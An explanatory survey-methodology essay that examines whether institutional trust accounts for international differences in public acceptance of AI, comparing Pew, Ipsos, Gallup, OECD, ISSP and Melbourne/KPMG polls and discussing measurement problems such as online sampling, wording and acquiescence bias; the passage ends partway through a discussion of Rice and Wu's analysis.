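# Does institutional trust explain why countries differ in their acceptance of AI?

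## What the question means: trust, acceptance and two kinds of comparison

Acceptance of artificial intelligence (AI) means a favourable judgement of its use or its effects in society. Polls in dozens of countries show that acceptance varies widely between them. A common explanation is institutional trust, which is confidence that bodies such as the government, civil service, courts and parliament will act competently and fairly. On this view, whether people accept or resist AI depends on whether they trust the institutions that use and regulate it.

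The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,532 adults in 32 countries in March and April 2026. It found that 70% of Malaysians saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products and services, compared with 38% of Americans and an average of 55% (Malay Mail, 2026). Trust seems to follow a similar pattern. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2026), includes an earlier poll in which only 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. Trust was highest in Southeast Asia, at 81% in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia.

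The simplest version of the explanation is that Southeast Asians like AI because they expect their governments to keep it under control, while Americans don't like it because they lack that expectation. This may be right, but "trust" and "acceptance" each cover several attitudes, and a difference between two countries is a different kind of fact from a difference between two people.

### Whom or what people trust

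The OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income democracies, runs the largest recurring survey devoted to trust in public institutions among its members. Its *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) defines trust as a person's belief that another person or institution will act in the positive way they expect. The economist Yann Algan argues for the same definition, and his *Trust and Social Capital* (2020) separates trust in institutions from interpersonal trust, the belief that most other people are trustworthy. Someone may have one without the other, for example by trusting most people but expecting the tax office to cheat.

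AI involves other kinds of trust. Trust in technology companies is the expectation that the firms building AI will behave responsibly. Trust in an AI system is confidence that a particular system will do its task well. For example, a patient can trust a hospital but doubt the software that reads its scans. Trust to regulate AI is confidence that a particular government will do so well. It is narrower than institutional trust, since a person may think the courts are fair and the civil service is honest but doubt that either understands AI.

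Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, argue that these kinds of trust are not interchangeable. They cite earlier work that links general trust to positive attitudes toward AI, and distrust of corporations to negative ones. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), an overview of surveys mainly from North America and Europe, found that people want careful regulation of AI but have only low to middling trust in technology companies to govern themselves. General trust in governments was often not high either. People who distrust both have reason to want rules but also to doubt that they will work.

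The distinction matters for the opening contrast because the American 31% and the Singaporean 81% measure trust to regulate AI. Answers also shift with the wording of the question. For *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*, published in 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their country to regulate AI effectively. A median of 55% did and 32% did not, with trust at 89% in India and 22% in Greece. Among Americans, 44% trusted their country to do this, well above the 31% in Stanford's report, and 47% did not. "Your country" may sound better to people than "your government", and "effectively" is a different test from "responsibly".

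A larger problem is that people's trust in their country to regulate AI also reflects their view of AI. Pew Research Center found that people who are more enthusiastic about AI are generally more likely to trust their country to regulate it. Trust might produce the enthusiasm, but people who see little danger in AI might equally see little that a regulator could get wrong. In many countries, this trust also varies with party affiliation or support for the governing coalition. Evidence that institutional trust explains acceptance therefore has to come from a measure of trust that does not involve AI.

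### How surveys measure trust in government

An OECD survey asks people how much they trust the national government on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). The OECD treats answers from 0 to 4 as low or no trust, 5 as neutral, and 6 to 10 as high or moderately high trust. The reported share of people who "trust" their government is usually the share who answered 6 or more.

In the third wave, conducted mostly between September and November 2025, an average of 40% of people across 33 member countries gave answers in the trusting range, 43% reported low or no trust, and 15% chose the midpoint. Trusting people were a majority in only eight countries: Australia, Canada, Iceland, Korea, Luxembourg, Mexico, Norway and Switzerland.

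Reducing eleven possible answers to three groups makes results easy to report but hides differences within each group. A person who moves from 5 to 6 changes the headline figure, but one who moves from 6 to 10 does not, so two countries with the same trusting share can differ a good deal in how strongly people trust. The samples are also mostly online panels that fill quotas for different groups of people, not random draws from the population.

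The choice of institution matters as well. In the OECD survey, people trust the police, courts and armed forces most, and they trust local government and the civil service more than the national government. People's experience of public services is linked much more closely to trust in the civil service and local government than to trust in the national government. Trust in the national government goes more with how people judge complex decisions, such as whether ministers use the best evidence and weigh the interests of future generations. Regulating AI is a complex, long-term decision, so trust in the national government is probably a better guide to attitudes to AI than trust in the civil service or local government.

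The United States, Singapore and Malaysia have not taken part in any of the three waves, so the OECD scale can't be used for the opening contrast. A test of the trust explanation that includes those countries needs trust figures from another source.

### Three things called acceptance

Acceptance also has several meanings. Koenig (2025), in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, sorts research on it into three groups. User acceptance is willingness to use AI oneself. Delegation acceptance is willingness to let AI make a decision or perform a role on one's behalf. Societal adoption acceptance is the judgement that AI's spread is good for society.

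One person can have different attitudes to using AI, letting it make decisions, and its effect on society. A nurse might use a chatbot every day to draft letters, refuse to let software decide which patient a doctor sees first, and believe that AI will on the whole harm society. These positions are consistent because the nurse can check a letter before sending it, cannot easily check a ranking of patients, and has no control over what AI does to the country's newspapers or job market.

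Many people in a country can be satisfied with AI as users and still think it is bad for the country. American opinion somewhat fits this pattern. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, 49% of American workers said that AI had saved them time at work, yet Americans were more likely than people in any other country in the poll to expect AI to make their national economy worse.

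*Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) examines delegation, using answers from 30,994 people in 35 countries about four roles for AI: companion, mental-health adviser, doctor and teacher of children. People were most willing to let AI be a companion. After adjustment for respondents' beliefs and feelings about AI, national baselines still differed by nearly 30 percentage points. Something about countries therefore matters beyond the individual attitudes measured, but the gap alone does not show that it is trust.

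The World Values Survey, an international survey of social and political beliefs, includes a question on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. In the provisional data that Flanders and Nungsari used, from 24 countries, 19,389 of the 33,803 people who gave a definite answer were favourable. The researchers decline to call these people supporters of AI, since someone can think AI is good for humanity without being willing to use a product or back a policy.

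Dreksler and colleagues separate what people think about AI from how they feel about it and how they act. Ipsos asks about both benefits and excitement, and someone can reasonably expect AI to bring benefits without being excited about it.

Institutional trust should matter more for some of these attitudes than for others. A person using a translation app can see whether it works without trusting the government. But someone whose benefit application passes through an algorithm depends on the agency that installed it. So even if trust predicts acceptance of AI in public services, it may not predict acceptance of chatbots or the belief that AI is good for humanity.

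A survey question about acceptance of AI can come close to measuring trust in government. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) describes a survey in which people rated their confidence that government agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes, including lower costs, protection of personal data and fair treatment. On average, 35% were confident of none of the six, and 22% were confident of five or all six. Respondents who distrust the government have reason to doubt its promises about AI, whatever they think of the technology, so some link between trust and acceptance is almost inevitable with this question.

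### Comparing people and comparing countries

Researchers can use the same survey answers to make two different comparisons. They can compare Norwegians who trust the government with Norwegians who do not, to see which group is more favourable to AI. A link found among people in the same country is an individual-level association. Researchers can also compare Norway's average level of trust and average view of AI with those of other countries. A link between national averages is a country-level association.

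The comparison within Norway rules out many explanations other than trust. The two Norwegians live under the same government and laws, in the same economy, and they answered the same questionnaire in roughly the same weeks, so none of these things can explain a difference between them. Their age, education and politics still can. Norway and Mexico differ in almost all the conditions the two Norwegians share, and any of these could produce a difference that seems to be caused by trust. Country-level comparisons also rest on few cases. A survey may have tens of thousands of respondents but only thirty or forty countries, so two or three unusual countries can create or hide a pattern.

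The two comparisons can give different answers. The OECD found that people who trust their government tend to be more positive about its use of AI, but people in high-trust countries are not necessarily more positive. Most people in both Norway and Switzerland trust their government, for example, yet Switzerland stands out for its positive expectations and Norway is among the more sceptical countries. Inferring individuals' views from country averages is a mistake that statisticians call the ecological fallacy. The reverse inference fails too, so each comparison needs its own evidence.

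### The rivals, and what an explanation has to do

Several other things vary between countries along with trust.

Income is an obvious possible explanation. Lippert (2026) reports in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* that concern is especially widespread in the high-income countries among the 37 that Pew surveyed. Democracy may matter because a free press and an open opposition give people more chance to hear about AI's failures. The substitution explanation is that people welcome AI because they distrust the humans it would replace, which reverses the trust explanation. Inequality and the welfare state may matter because losing a job to a machine is more frightening where public benefits are limited and the profits go to a few. Belief in science may explain what others attribute to belief in government. Flanders and Nungsari found that general optimism about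 science and technology was the strongest predictor of a favourable view of AI in their pooled data.

Survey method may also account for part of the pattern. Within a week of Pew's gloomy headline about jobs, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported that optimism outweighed concern in a Gallup poll, also of 37 countries. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled.

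Trust can explain the differences between countries only if three conditions hold. It must vary between countries in the same direction as acceptance, it must still be linked to acceptance after researchers account for these rival explanations, and it must affect acceptance through a plausible process.

The direction of trust's effect is the easiest to check, but its size matters too. Suppose the share of trusting people is 50 percentage points higher in one country than in another, which is the gap between Singapore and the United States on regulating AI, and the countries differ in no other way. For trust alone to produce a 32-point gap in acceptance, like the one between Malaysia and the United States, trusting people would have to be 64 points more likely than distrusting people to accept AI (0.64 × 50 = 32). That is a very large effect for an attitude. When Flanders and Nungsari sorted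 their respondents into eleven groups by values and social position, the most favourable group was at 62.2% and the least favourable at 49.1%, a difference of 13 points. A smaller effect on individuals could be enough if living in a well-governed country also reassured people who distrust its government. But then the explanation is about the country people live in, and individual-level evidence will not be enough to support it.

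Allowing for rival explanations means, roughly, comparing countries that are similar in income, democracy and other rival factors, and checking whether the more trusting ones still accept AI more. But income and democracy may themselves affect how much people trust their institutions. If so, adjusting for them also removes some of the influence of trust. A weak result after these adjustments is therefore evidence against the trust explanation, but does not refute it.

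The leading proposal for how trust affects acceptance is trust transfer, the idea that trust in institutions extends to the technologies they use or regulate. Flanders and Nungsari describe a "stewardship pathway", in which people favour AI because they expect legitimate institutions to govern it responsibly, and contrast it with a substitution pathway, in which people favour AI as a replacement for institutions they distrust. They also warn that a correlate found around the world may reflect different mechanisms in different places. Their own data cannot separate the two pathways, because the World Values Survey has no question on whether people want AI to replace a particular institution. If trust transfers, the people readiest to let an agency use AI should be those who trust it most, whereas under substitution they should be those who think its officials are corrupt or biased.

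## What the polls show and how far they can be compared

Most of the evidence on how much countries differ in their acceptance of AI comes from six international surveys. Their results partly agree, but the pollsters asked different questions of different kinds of people, and some of the gap between richer and poorer countries probably comes from how the pollsters found their respondents.

### Six surveys

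Pew Research Center ran two of the six polls. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) describes the earlier one, which asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew put the question to 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and to 5,023 Americans in June. It interviewed people by phone in 13 countries, most of them European, and face to face in ten. In Australia and the United States, it used standing panels recruited at random. The later poll is the 37-country one that Lippert presents.

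Gallup's survey, which Diego-Rosell reports, asked people how they felt about AI and about its effects on their lives. According to Chalfant, most adults who were aware of AI in 25 of the 37 countries expected it to improve their daily lives. Majorities in only 18 countries expected it to be good for their country.

Ipsos (2026) polled people under 75 online in 32 countries within two weeks. Respondents agreed or disagreed with statements such as "Products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks".

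The poll by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG covered 47 countries, the most of the six. Its main measure, reported in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), is whether people are willing to trust AI systems, for example by relying on their output or giving them information. Overall, 46% of people are willing to do so.

The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) is a long-running collaboration in which research institutes ask people in their own countries a common set of questions. In *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026) analysed ISSP answers from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries. The answers covered worry about jobs and comfort with riding in a driverless car and being operated on by a robot.

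| Survey | Countries | Date and method | What people judged | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew 2025, Poushter and colleagues | 25 | January to June 2025; phone, face to face, random panels | Excited or concerned about more AI in daily life | Mainly concerned: 50% in the US and Italy, 16% in South Korea |
| Pew 2026, Lippert | 37 | Published September 2026 | Whether AI will bring job loss or growth | More people expect loss |
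| Gallup 2026, Chalfant | 37 | Published September 2026 | Positive or negative feelings about AI | Positive feelings lead in 34 countries |
| Ipsos 2026 | 32 | March and April 2026; online | Whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | Agree: 85% in China, 34% in Canada |
| Melbourne/KPMG, Gillespie and colleagues | 47 | Published 2025 | Willingness to trust AI systems | 57% in emerging economies, 39% in advanced ones |
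| ISSP, Bautista and colleagues | 29 | Late 2022 to early 2026; methods vary | Worry that machines and AI will take over many jobs within ten years | Worried: about 82% in the Philippines, 43% in Finland |

### Where people are wary and where they are keen

In most of these surveys, people in rich Western countries, especially English-speaking ones, are warier of AI than people in emerging economies and much of Asia. In the Ipsos poll, Canadians were the least likely to see more benefits than drawbacks in AI, followed by Germans (37%) and the British, French, Dutch and Americans (all 38%). China was the most favourable country, followed by India (80%), Indonesia (77%) and Thailand (74%).

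Other polls show a similar pattern. GZERO Media (2026) describes one in which the United States and Canada had the highest net share of people who thought AI would make society worse. Nigeria was the most optimistic country, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. A chart in Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) plots trust in AI against its use at work. India and Nigeria are at the top on both, while the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Germany are low.

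There are exceptions in both directions. Singapore and South Korea are rich, but 68% and 67% of their people told Ipsos that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Gillespie and colleagues name five advanced economies with comparatively high trust and acceptance: Israel, Latvia, Norway, Singapore and Switzerland. Norway is a slightly surprising inclusion, because the OECD found Norwegians to be among the more sceptical about their government's use of AI. Perhaps they like the technology more than the idea of officials using it. Among emerging economies, Brazil is an exception in Pew's 2025 survey, with 48% mainly concerned. The Philippines had the highest level of concern on all three questions Bautista and colleagues studied.

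People in rich countries are also wary of AI in different ways: many Americans are anxious about it, while many Germans seem unimpressed. Ipsos asked separately whether AI products made people nervous and whether they made them excited. People in English-speaking countries were the most nervous, with 67% in Canada and Australia, 65% in New Zealand, 64% in the United States, 63% in Ireland and 62% in Britain. India, at 63%, was the only other country in that range. In Germany 41% were nervous and in Poland 37%, both below the 50% average. But Germans were hardly more excited than Americans (37% and 33%).

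A government that people trust could plausibly calm someone who is afraid of AI, but it's harder to see how it would persuade someone who doesn't expect AI to be much use.

### How the question changes the answer

In Pew's 2025 survey, excitement was ahead of concern in only two of the 25 countries, Israel (29% to 21%) and South Korea (22% to 16%). A year later, Gallup found positive feelings ahead of negative ones in 34 of 37 countries. Global opinion is unlikely to have become more positive in between, because Lippert reports that concern had grown in some places by 2026.

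The wording explains much of the difference. Pew's question had a middle answer, which was the most popular choice in 15 of the 25 countries. In South Korea 61% of people chose it, so comparing excitement with concern there covers only the remaining minority. People can also be more concerned than excited about something and still feel positive about it. For example, someone might support a new motorway but worry about the traffic more than they look forward to the drive. Someone who felt that way about AI would count as mainly concerned in Pew's survey, but might well tell Gallup that their feelings were positive.

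Even within one country, poll results can depend heavily on how the question is worded. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys from 2026, all with randomly recruited respondents, and found more negative than positive answers in each. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected more good. The favourable share was almost four times as large in the Quinnipiac poll as in Pew's, while the unfavourable share was only three points higher.

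We can therefore be fairly sure which way American opinion leans, but not what percentage of Americans "accept AI". If one country's figure came from Pew and another's from Gallup, differences in wording alone could produce a gap of 25 points.

Comparing countries within one survey is safer than comparing them across surveys, because everyone answers the same question. If a wording raised or lowered every country's figure by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same. Rankings from differently worded surveys often do roughly match, but Brazil is an exception. It was the fourth most concerned of the 25 countries in Pew's survey, whereas Ipsos found only 41% of Brazilians nervous, a smaller share than in most of its 32 countries. The two companies worded their questions differently and also surveyed different groups of Brazilians.

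### How much of the variation lies between countries

According to Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), whether people are positive or sceptical about AI depends on where they live, but the ISSP data suggest that country matters fairly little. Bautista and colleagues found that differences between countries account for only about 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes, while the rest is between people in the same country.

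This figure is the intraclass correlation, the share of all variation in answers that lies between countries and not between people within them:

intraclass correlation = variance between countries ÷ (variance between countries + variance within countries)

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The intraclass correlation would be 0 if every country had the same average, and 1 if countries differed but everyone within each country gave the same answer.

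A figure of 6% sounds too small to fit the large gaps in the polls, but it does fit. Imagine two countries of equal size. In one, 62% of people favour AI, and in the other 38% do. Count each favourable answer as 1 and every other answer as 0:

- The overall average is 0.5, and each person's answer is 0.5 away from it, so the total variance is 0.5² = 0.25.
- Each country's average is 0.12 away from the overall average, so the variance between countries is 0.12² = 0.0144.
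- The share between countries is 0.0144 ÷ 0.25, or about 6%.

In one country 62% of people favour AI, and in the other 38% do, a gap of 24 points. The majorities disagree, but 38% of people in each country share the view of the other country's majority. Knowing which of the two countries someone lives in improves a guess about their opinion from 50% correct to 62%.

Bautista and colleagues used a logistic model, which estimates how much the underlying tendency to give a certain answer varies from country to country. The arithmetic is slightly different, but here too a low intraclass correlation is compatible with large differences between countries. On average, about 60% of people in the 29 countries they studied worry about AI taking jobs. With that average and an intraclass correlation of 6%, the model would predict that about 95% of countries fall between roughly 38% and 79%. The actual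 range is close to this, from 43% in Finland to 82% in the Philippines.

A broader set of countries might differ more than those in the ISSP figure, since 19 of the 29 are European. India, the Philippines and South Africa are the only emerging economies, and China, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand are missing. The simple method from the two-country example can be applied to Ipsos's published national results, which include those four countries. With each country counted equally, about 8% of the variation in whether people see more benefits than drawbacks lies between countries, even though the national figures range from 34% to 85%. The same calculation gives about 4% for whether people were mainly concerned in Pew's 2025 survey.

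So an explanation based only on country characteristics, such as institutions, income or democracy, can account for less than a tenth of the differences between people. Differences between countries still matter because governments and elections respond to majorities. A country where 62% favour AI may well adopt different laws from one where 38% do.

### Where false differences come from

Chance alone produces small differences between countries' results. Ipsos interviewed only about 500 people in each of 17 of its 32 countries, which gives those figures a margin of error of about 5 points. Malaysia's 70%, Singapore's 68% and South Korea's 67% are therefore indistinguishable. But chance can't produce a gap of 30 points, and it is as likely to shrink a gap as to widen it. Errors that shift the figures for all the poorer countries in the same direction are a bigger problem.

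The most serious problem in comparing the polls comes from online samples. These exclude few people in a rich country, but in a poorer one they can exclude much of the countryside. Ipsos warns that its samples in 15 countries are more urban, more educated or more affluent than the population. Those 15 include all but one of the 13 countries where people were most convinced of AI's benefits, the exception being South Korea.

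The people online polls miss tend to be less keen on AI. Gillespie and colleagues found that younger, higher-income and university-educated people are more likely to trust and accept it. Poushter and colleagues found that in Greece, 52% of those who go online less often were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 20% of those who are online almost constantly.

Suppose half of a country's adults are online, and 75% of them see more benefits than drawbacks in AI, compared with 45% of the offline half. The true national figure is 60%, but an online poll would report 75%. The same poll would not make this error in a country where everyone is online, so a comparison of the two countries would be off by 15 points.

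Real figures suggest that the problem is large. In the Ipsos poll, 89% of Indonesians said they had a good understanding of what AI is, the highest share of any country. A year earlier, 43% of the Indonesians whom Pew interviewed face to face had heard nothing about AI. Ipsos weights its samples to match the census, but giving more weight to the older Indonesians who took part can't supply the opinions of those who have never been online.

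Polls that use panels anyone can join also risk collecting careless or insincere answers. Roser left such polls out of his comparison. He cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked the same question of its randomly recruited panel, 3% did.

Pollsters who reach the whole population have to decide how to handle people who have never heard of AI. Pew read everyone a one-sentence description of AI and then asked how they felt about it. In Kenya, 49% of adults said they had heard nothing about AI, but only 10% declined to say how they felt, so at least 39% gave an opinion about something they had just heard described. Such answers probably aren't very stable. In India, 26% didn't answer the question about feelings, compared with 1% in Germany, so the Indian percentages for both excitement and concern are lower than they would be if everyone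 had answered.

When Gallup asked about daily life, it dealt with the problem differently, reporting only the answers of people who were aware of AI. This avoids uninformed opinions but makes countries harder to compare, because people who know more about AI tend to like it more. Poushter and colleagues found that 39% of South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited about it, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. If half of a country's adults are aware of AI and 60% of those expect it to improve their lives, the published figure would be 60%, though only 30% of all adults are known to be optimistic. Where nearly everyone has heard of AI, the two figures are almost the same. Like online sampling, this rule makes poorer countries look more enthusiastic.

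Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, and this may be more common in some countries than in others. Surveys that ask people to agree or disagree, as Ipsos does, are open to this bias. One check is whether people agree with statements that pull in opposite directions. In India, 79% said that AI products made them excited and 63% said that they made them nervous. In Thailand, the figures were 77% and 61%. People can feel both, but Ipsos got a stranger result when it asked how people's trust in an AI tool would change if they knew that advertisers had influenced its answers. In India, 54% said they would trust it more, compared with 6% in Canada. It is hard to believe that most Indian internet users would really trust such a tool more. They may have misread the question, or many of them may pick favourable answers by habit.

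A habit of agreeing with survey statements can't explain all of Asia's enthusiasm, because people who agreed with everything would also have said they were nervous. In China, 83% were excited about AI and 40% were nervous. The figures were 76% and 43% in Indonesia, and 74% and 40% in South Korea.

Japanese respondents seem to have the opposite habit. Japan had the highest share of people in Pew's survey who had heard a lot about AI (53%), but the lowest share in Ipsos's who said they understood what it is (48%). Stanford HAI notes that Japan also had some of the lowest rates of agreement across all the statements in the previous year's poll. Low excitement in Japan may partly reflect modest or cautious answering.

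Some people also tend to choose the ends of a scale. When Pew asked about trust in one's own country to regulate AI, 71% of Indians picked the strongest answer, and the next highest share was 39%, in Israel. Extreme answers matter most when researchers average a scale or report only its top category. They matter less when "very" and "somewhat" worried are combined into one group, as Bautista and colleagues did. Even with grouped answers, people who avoid the middle of an 11-point scale will more often count as either comfortable or uncomfortable with driverless cars. This would enlarge both groups rather than consistently make poorer countries look keener.

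Translation is harder to check. "Nervous", "concerned" and "worried" differ in strength in English, and a translator has to find a word of about the same strength in Thai or Turkish. English-speaking countries share the original word, which might partly explain why their answers about nervousness are so alike. But Australians, Americans and Canadians were also among the six most concerned publics in Pew's survey, which used a different word, so the word "nervous" can't fully explain the similarity. Translation could widen or narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and neither is obviously more likely.

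The date of the interviews can matter too. The ISSP's fieldwork ran from late 2022 to early 2026, so some people answered around the time of ChatGPT's release and others more than three years later. In Ipsos's polls, attitudes shifted suddenly between 2022 and 2023 but rather little afterwards. Between 2025 and 2026, no country's share of excited people changed by more than 8 points. Differing dates could therefore reorder countries with similar results, but they are unlikely to create a gap of 30 points. They would exaggerate the contrast between rich and poor countries only if pollsters had systematically interviewed one group earlier.

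### How much of the gap between rich and poor countries is real

Pew's 2025 survey avoids the worst of these problems. It drew national samples, didn't depend on internet access in poorer countries, and had people choose between balanced options, so a habit of agreeing with statements couldn't skew the results. One weakness is that people may be more polite to an interviewer in their home than to one on the phone, and nine of the ten countries with face-to-face interviews are middle-income. But politeness would presumably make poorer countries look more positive about AI, not less.

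The Pew and Ipsos polls have 22 countries in common. Seven are middle-income: Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa and Turkey. The other 15 are high-income. The table gives the average for each group, with every country counted equally.

| Survey and answer | Seven middle-income countries | Fifteen high-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Ipsos 2026: AI products make me excited | 64% | 40% |
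| Ipsos 2026: AI products make me nervous | 49% | 49% |
| Pew 2025, Poushter and colleagues: more excited than concerned | 15% | 16% |
| Pew 2025: more concerned than excited | 33% | 36% |
| Pew 2025: equally concerned and excited | 41% | 45% |

In the online poll, people in the poorer countries are much more excited about AI than people in the richer ones, and no less nervous. In Pew's survey, there is no gap in excitement, and the gap in concern is only 3 points. Even that gap may be due to missing answers, because about 11% of people in the poorer countries did not answer, compared with 3% in the richer ones.

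The difference in wording doesn't easily explain this discrepancy. If people in poorer countries were far more excited than people in rich ones and equally nervous, more of them should have called themselves mainly excited when asked to weigh the two feelings. The middle category doesn't explain it either, because people in poorer countries chose it slightly less often. The polls are a year apart, and "products and services using AI" may sound more appealing than AI's growing use in daily life. But much of the discrepancy most likely arose because Ipsos reached the more connected part of the population in six of the seven poorer countries (all except Argentina), and because some respondents tended to agree with statements regardless of their content.

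The gap between richer and poorer countries is probably real but a good deal smaller than the Ipsos figures imply, and its size depends on whether the question is about excitement, concern or trust. Gillespie and colleagues found that people in emerging economies were still more trusting and accepting of AI after adjustment for age and education. This partly corrects for unrepresentative samples, although a young graduate in Lagos who answers surveys may still differ from one who doesn't. Lippert also reports widespread concern in high-income countries, which points to a real difference.

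Other contrasts are more reliable. Americans, Canadians and Australians are among the most wary of AI in both the Pew and the Ipsos data, and Ipsos regards its samples in those three countries as representative of adults under 75. South Koreans are among the most favourable in both, also with a representative sample, and Bautista and colleagues found them consistently more comfortable than most with driverless cars and robotic surgery. South Korea and the United States are both rich democracies where nearly everyone can answer a poll, so comparing them tests the trust explanation better than comparing Malaysia with the United States. Malaysia's 70% comes from about 500 people who are more urban, educated or affluent than Malaysians in general, so the 32-point gap that trust would have to explain may be several points too wide.

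## How trust in institutions can make a person more accepting of AI

Institutional trust could raise a country's acceptance of AI most directly by making individual people more accepting of it. Most people can't judge an AI system for themselves, but they have opinions about the institutions that use and regulate it. According to the trust transfer explanation, they use these opinions to decide what to think of the AI.

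### How trust transfer works

Imagine a woman whose local council has started using AI to sort claims for housing benefit. She doesn't know how often the software makes mistakes, and reading its code wouldn't help her. But she has dealt with the council for years. If she thinks it is competent and fair, she will assume that it tested the software, checks doubtful cases and corrects errors. She will then expect the software to do less harm and more good, which will make her more willing to accept it.

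Suppose a council's software would settle a woman's claim two weeks sooner, but a wrongful refusal would be 20 times as bad for her as the quicker decision is good. It makes sense for her to accept the software if she thinks the chance of a wrongful refusal is below 1 in 20. She trusts the council to catch mistakes, so she thinks the chance is 1 in 50. Her neighbour, who thinks the council is careless, estimates 1 in 10 and would rather wait. They know equally little about AI and want the same things from the council, but they choose differently because they don't trust it equally.

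Such trust can be misplaced. The OECD gives the example of the Netherlands, where a government algorithm disproportionately targeted families with dual nationality or migrant backgrounds. The authorities wrongly accused 26,000 families of fraud.

Researchers developed the idea of trust transfer while studying earlier technologies. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) argued that distrust of how experts and officials managed risks was central to public conflicts over risk, and that these conflicts did not come from ignorance or irrationality. In *Salient value similarity, social trust, and risk/benefit perception*, Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000) defined "social trust" as a willingness to rely on the people responsible for managing a technology.

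Studies of nuclear power found the pattern that trust transfer predicts. *How does trust affect acceptance of a nuclear power plant (NPP)*, a survey of people living near a Chinese plant, cites Swiss research in which people with more trust saw more benefit and less risk in nuclear power. Most people could not evaluate complex information about the risks and benefits of gene technology, so they relied on social trust, according to *Building public trust and acceptance towards spray-on RNAi biopesticides*.

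*Searching for New Human Behavior Model in Explaining Energy Transition* notes that people rely on trust mainly when they know little about a risk. Trust should therefore matter less for AI tools they use every day.

People may also trust an institution and still reject its technology. *The Effects of Epistemic Trust and Social Trust on Public Acceptance* describes a study of a referendum in Storuman, Sweden, on whether to host a nuclear waste repository, which found that the public may reject such a proposal even where social trust exists. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that this happens because people can trust the experts but doubt that the science is advanced enough. This could easily happen with AI, since someone may think a regulator is honest and capable but doubt that anyone understands AI systems well enough to control them.

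### What people expect of government AI

The OECD's 2025 survey asked about six outcomes of government AI, and the answers provide detailed evidence on whether people who trust their government also have confidence in its use of AI. People were more confident that AI would be useful to the government than that the government would use it responsibly. On average, 43% were confident that AI would make services better suited to individual needs, and 42% that it would reduce costs. Fewer were confident that agencies would keep humans in charge of critical decisions (37%), treat people fairly (35%), be open about their use of AI (34%) or protect personal data (32%).

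The OECD sorted respondents into four groups by the number of outcomes they were confident of:

- Very positive (five or six outcomes): 22%
- Moderately positive (three or four): 19%
- Moderately sceptical (one or two): 25%
- Very sceptical (none): 35%

The "very sceptical" label is a little misleading because it includes anyone who chose the midpoint or "don't know" for all six outcomes, and some of these people may have had no opinion. Together, these two options made up as much as a quarter of the answers.

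Adding up the six percentages shows that the average person was confident of about 2.2 outcomes. The OECD used a regression to see who was confident of more. A regression estimates how much one characteristic matters among people who are alike in the others. The OECD compared people in the same country and adjusted for their age, education, knowledge of AI, trust in the national government and civil service, and opinions on many aspects of how they were governed.

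| Group | Comparison group | Additional outcomes they were confident of |
|---|---|---|
| Expect the government to regulate new technology appropriately | Do not expect this | 0.75 |
| Could explain AI to others | Do not know what AI is | 0.74 |
| Expect the government to balance the interests of different generations | Do not expect this | 0.40 |
| Expect their country to reduce greenhouse gas emissions | Do not expect this | 0.39 |
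| Aged 18 to 29 | Aged 50 or over | 0.35 |
| Trust the national government | Have low or no trust in it | About 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Expect agencies to use personal data only for legitimate purposes | Do not expect this | 0.25 |
| Men | Women | 0.21 |

Confidence in regulation had the strongest link of any opinion about government. A difference of 0.75 spread evenly over six outcomes is equivalent to being 12.5 percentage points more likely to be confident of each one.

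General trust in the national government had a smaller link. The OECD describes it as weaker than the links with long-term issues such as emissions, and its chart shows only results of 0.2 or more. This gives the range in the table, in which trusting people were roughly 3 to 6 points more likely to be confident of each outcome. The range probably understates the full influence of trust, because the regression holds constant whether people expect the government to regulate well and handle data properly, and people will often expect those things because they trust the government.

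People may trust what an agency already does but not its use of AI. About 52% of people thought public agencies would use their personal data only for legitimate purposes, but only 32% were confident that agencies using AI would protect such data from unauthorised access or misuse. So at least 20% of people trusted agencies to use their data legitimately but lacked confidence that agencies using AI would protect it. The questions differ somewhat, which may explain part of the gap, since an agency with good intentions can still suffer a data breach.

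### Trust measured without mentioning AI

A better test of trust transfer uses trust questions unrelated to AI. In *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, Rice and Wu (2025) analysed a Pew telephone survey of 32,330 adults in 20 economies. Between December 2019 and March 2020, well before the release of ChatGPT, Pew asked them whether the development of AI had mostly been a good or a bad thing for society. Of those who chose one or the other, 65% said it was good.

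Pew also asked how much people trusted the national government, the military, the news media, scientists and business leaders to do what is right for their country. Rice and Wu averaged the five answers into a trust score from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("a lot"). They then adjusted for sex, age, education, religiousness, opinions about science, exposure to science news and where people lived.

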